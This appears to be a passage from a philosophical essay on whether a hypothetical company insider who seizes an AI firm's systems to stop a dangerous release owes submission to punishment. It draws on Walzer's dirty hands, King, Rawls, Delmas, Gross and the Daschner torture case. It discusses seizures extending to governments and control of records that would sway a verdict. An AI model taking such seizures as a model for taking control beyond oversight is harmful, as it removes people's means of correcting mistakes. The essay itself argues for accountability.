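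Walzer ends his article by saying that we can't punish the politician "without getting our own hands dirty", and that we must then find a way to bear a penalty ourselves. De Wijze (2018), in *Punishing “Dirty Hands”*, explains that this leads to a regress. If punishing people with dirty hands dirties ours, somebody should punish us, and then somebody should punish them, without end. He quotes Zaibert's earlier book *Rethinking Punishment*, which makes the broader claim that no punisher, however just, is ever completely innocent. One of the book's examples is Captain Vere in Herman Melville's *Billy Budd*, who has a young sailor hanged for a blow that accidentally killed the man who had falsely accused him. De Wijze thinks that Vere was justified, that he committed a grave injustice, and that he was right to feel disturbed by it for the rest of his life.

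De Wijze replies that trivial punishments don't dirty anyone's hands, so there must be a threshold, but he admits he can't see how to stop the regress above it. The insider's willingness to submit would help, because a judge who sentences someone against their will for doing right may wrong them. An insider who has freely agreed to accept the court's decision has much less to complain about, so the judge has less to answer for.

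### Civil disobedience

The best-known defence of accepting punishment is Martin Luther King's *Letter from Birmingham Jail*, written in April 1963 while he was jailed for marching against segregation in defiance of a court order. He wrote that people who break an unjust law must do it openly, lovingly and with a willingness to accept the penalty. He argued that someone who accepts prison to rouse the community's conscience is "expressing the highest respect for law".

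The philosopher John Rawls made accepting the legal consequences part of his definition of civil disobedience in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He had in mind a nearly just society in which a minority breaks the law to appeal to the majority's sense of justice. The protesters show fidelity to law, even while disobeying a particular law or policy, by acting in public, avoiding violence and accepting the legal consequences. Rawls also thought their openness helps convince others that they are sincere. But he thought judges should take the nature of the protest into account and reduce the sentence, or sometimes suspend it.

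Kaufmyn, who acted in front of reporters and said that she would accept the consequences, fits this account reasonably well. The insider doesn't, because they planned in secret and relied on control of the systems rather than an appeal to anyone's conscience. King's demonstrators left the decision with the public, who could have seen the marchers in jail and changed nothing. The insider has already settled whether the release goes ahead by seizing the systems, so they can't claim, by accepting punishment afterwards, that they were asking others to decide.

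The insider may still have a duty to accept punishment, even though King's reasons for it don't apply, because fidelity to law matters more in the insider's case than in the protester's. A protester who sits on a doorstep threatens the legal system very little, and few people would worry if she slipped away before the police arrived. The insider has taken a public decision away from the public, and accepting punishment is one of the few ways left to show that they don't claim a general right to do so.

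Candice Delmas, in *A Duty to Resist* (2018), argues that people who resist injustice don't always owe submission. She thinks philosophers have concentrated too much on polite, public protest and neglected other lawbreaking that may be justified, including secret lawbreaking. People who helped slaves escape from the American South acted in secret and had good reason to avoid arrest, because they could have helped nobody else if they had given themselves up, and they owed no respect to the laws that protected slavery. Accepting a penalty can also suggest that it is fair.

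Secrecy can be justified for the insider in version A too, but only until they have halted the release, because the company would have stopped them. After that, they have no need to hide. Handing control to a regulator or a judge, which they ought to do anyway, would deal with any worry that the managers will restart the release as soon as the insider is arrested.

The strongest part of Delmas's case concerns unjust courts. If the government wants the dangerous system for itself and the judges do what the government says, the insider's surrender could bring about the catastrophe. The insider would then owe those judges no obedience, though Kaliayev submitted to worse ones. They would still owe the public the evidence, and should be ready to face a fair court if one became available. Here too we should be suspicious of claims that a court is unjust, since people who dislike its likely verdict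 often decide that it is corrupt.

### A defence afterwards and permission beforehand

A court can be lenient to someone who has already acted and still not permit others to do the same. Israel's Supreme Court relied on this distinction in September 1999, in a case about security service interrogators who shook suspects violently, tied them in painful positions and kept them awake. A government commission had approved moderate physical pressure in 1987, reasoning that interrogators who used it to prevent attacks could rely on the necessity defence.

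The judges held that the service had no legal power to use these methods. They accepted that an interrogator who used force to find a hidden bomb might be able to plead necessity if the state prosecuted him. But the defence concerns one person's response to an emergency that nobody could plan for, so the government couldn't base standing instructions on it. The interrogator would have to act without permission and explain himself afterwards.

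The court weakened this by adding that the attorney general could adopt guidelines on when to prosecute. An interrogator who knows the guidelines has something close to permission, and Israeli human rights groups have complained that prosecutors rarely bring charges. The lawyer Alan Dershowitz proposed instead that a judge issue a warrant before any torture, so that somebody would be accountable for it. Meisels (2007), in *Torture and the Problem of Dirty Hands*, thinks that this, too, is best understood as a case of dirty hands. The law review article *Heaven* describes the argument that officials would come to use such procedures routinely, so it is better to ban torture outright and make rare exceptions without acknowledging them.

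Unacknowledged exceptions would be disastrous in the insider's case because they would let whoever was in power decide in private which seizures to overlook. Permission given beforehand is less worrying for AI than for torture, provided it goes to the right person. A law could authorise a regulator to halt a dangerous release, so that nobody would have to do wrong to stop it, but it could not safely authorise a seizure by whichever employee is most convinced of the danger.

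The legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen suggested in a 1984 article, *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, that the law could give the public and judges different messages. He imagined the two groups in separate soundproof rooms. The public hears only the rules for conduct, such as "don't steal, even under threat". The judges hear the rules for deciding cases, which might tell them to acquit somebody who stole because a gangster threatened their child. People would resist threats as firmly as they could, and judges would still be fair to those who gave in. Real societies can't separate the two groups completely, but Dan-Cohen thought they sometimes do so partially, because most people know the prohibitions better than the defences.

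For seizures, the two messages would be "never do it" and "be merciful to the insider in version A". Keeping them separate would almost certainly fail, because the people the first message is meant for are clever, well informed and likely to have read about the second. There is also something objectionable about a legal system that works only while citizens don't understand it.

In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), the legal scholar Oren Gross argues that governments facing an emergency shouldn't stretch the law until it permits whatever they want to do. Under his proposal, an official who believes that an illegal act is necessary to protect the public may have to commit it, but must then disclose it openly and wait for the public's judgment. The public can approve the act afterwards, for instance through an acquittal, a pardon or a law that protects the official from liability. If the public refuses,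 the official faces the ordinary penalties. Gross thinks officials will hesitate because they can't know beforehand whether the public will approve.

Gross's model relies heavily on the public's judgment. People who have just been frightened may approve almost anything, and in version A they would have to be grateful for being saved from something that never happened. The model is also meant for officials, who already have a duty to protect people and superiors who can dismiss them. A private person could still meet its two main requirements by disclosing everything and leaving the verdict to others. The public's approval does not count if the insider withholds evidence or arranges the verdict.

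### The Daschner case

In September 2002 Magnus Gäfgen, a law student, kidnapped eleven-year-old Jakob von Metzler in Frankfurt. The police arrested Gäfgen after he collected the ransom, but he wouldn't tell them where the boy was. Wolfgang Daschner, the deputy head of the Frankfurt police, thought that Jakob might still be alive and in great danger. He ordered an officer to threaten Gäfgen with severe pain, and within minutes Gäfgen told them where to look. The police found the body of Jakob, whom Gäfgen had killed on the day of the kidnapping.

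Daschner recorded his order in the police file. In December 2004 a Frankfurt court convicted him and the officer who had made the threat. The judges held that necessity neither justified nor excused the threat, because the constitution protects everyone's dignity without exception and because the police had not yet tried everything else. But they took into account that both men had been trying to save a child, and imposed about the lightest sanction available. Daschner received a warning and a suspended fine of €10,800, which he would have to pay only if he reoffended.

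This looks like the combination Walzer wanted. The court said plainly that Daschner had committed a crime, and it acknowledged his reasons by giving him a mild sentence. Unlike the judges who condemned Dudley and Stephens, it didn't have to leave mercy to the government. By convicting Daschner, it also recognised the wrong to Gäfgen, which is harder to do for a murderer than for the insider's colleagues. In 2011 another court ordered the state of Hesse to pay Gäfgen €3,000. Nick complains in *Do Dirty Handed Public Officials Owe Reparations* that writers on dirty hands have treated such debts to victims as an afterthought.

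In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the threat was inhuman treatment and that the fines were almost token, so they would do little to deter other officers. It was also troubled that Daschner had later become the head of another police authority. If a police chief can expect a suspended fine and another senior post, the penalty starts to look like a fee for permission to make such threats.

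Neither court could have satisfied everybody, because Daschner's sentence had to be fair to him and also deter the next officer, who might threaten the wrong man. These aims conflict more sharply in the insider's case. A suspended fine would be a reasonable sentence for the insider in version A, who did less to anyone than Daschner did to Gäfgen, but it would do almost nothing to deter people thinking of taking over an AI company. A court might do better to keep the prison sentence short and permanently ban the insider from any position with similar access. The ban would deter people who want power, while an honest insider would lose comparatively little.

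### Seizures that nobody can judge

Daschner could answer for his order because the courts had power over him. Whether the insider can do the same depends on what they have seized and how long they keep it. If they stop one release and hand the systems to a judge that week, a court can hear the evidence and send them to prison. They will have defied the authorities during the emergency, but if the defiance was short, they can later answer for that too.

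The more control the insider takes, the less a promise to submit means. Appearing in court isn't submission if the insider could ignore the court's orders without consequences. An insider who controls the records that would show whether the danger was real has already influenced the verdict, even if they never threaten anyone. One whose power extended to the government could stage a trial, accept a modest penalty and go on ruling.

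One could conclude that such people can't have dirty hands and are simply wrongdoers. Walzer quotes Camus's view that political action has limits, and that action which must go beyond them can be just only if it "at least accepts death". If being answerable is part of what makes a terrible act tolerable, an act that destroys the means of answering for it can't be tolerable.

That conclusion is too strong. Walzer says that politicians with dirty hands usually go unpunished, and he doesn't think this makes their acts any less right or their hands any cleaner. We can also imagine a version A in which only lasting control over every government would prevent human extinction. It would be hard to insist that someone should let everyone die because taking control would leave no court to try them.

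But such a person has far more to justify, because they have also taken away everyone's means of correcting a mistake. An insider who can't be removed is much more likely to cause a disaster than one who leaves within a week, if only because nobody will be able to stop them when they go wrong. In the earlier worked example, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the seizure itself led to disaster was enough to cancel all the good it was expected to do. So a seizure by someone who can't be held to account might conceivably be right, but nobody planning one could have good enough grounds for believing it.

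An insider who has two ways to try to stop the release should therefore choose the one that leaves them easier to arrest, even if it is somewhat less likely to work. They can prepare for this by giving the evidence to someone independent beforehand and limiting how long they can keep control.

### What willingness to be punished shows

Rawls was right that accepting punishment is some evidence of sincerity. People who only want money or power will usually try to avoid prison. The insider in version D is the least likely to give up control and stand trial, because that would mean losing what they wanted.

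But people can be sincere and wrong, and some have died bravely for dreadful causes. The careless insider in version C may be as willing to go to prison as the insider in version A, or perhaps more willing, because they have fewer doubts. Accepting punishment may not even take much courage if Kant was right that a threat can't deter someone who expects to die otherwise. The insider's willingness to go to prison then shows how certain they are, but not whether they had good reason to be certain.

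Submitting to punishment does not always show good motives. After his failed coup in Munich in 1923, Adolf Hitler told the court that he alone bore the responsibility, and used the trial to make himself famous across Germany. The judges sentenced him to five years, and he served less than nine months after the verdict. He had no choice about standing trial, but the case shows that an ambitious person can benefit from one. An insider who is drawn to the role of guilty saviour might also enjoy a public sacrifice, especially if they expect a pardon.

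Promises to submit are worth even less than submission, because anyone can make them. Giving up control and releasing the evidence are worth more, whatever the motive, because they let a court investigate the danger and leave the insider unable to do much more harm if the danger turns out not to have been real.
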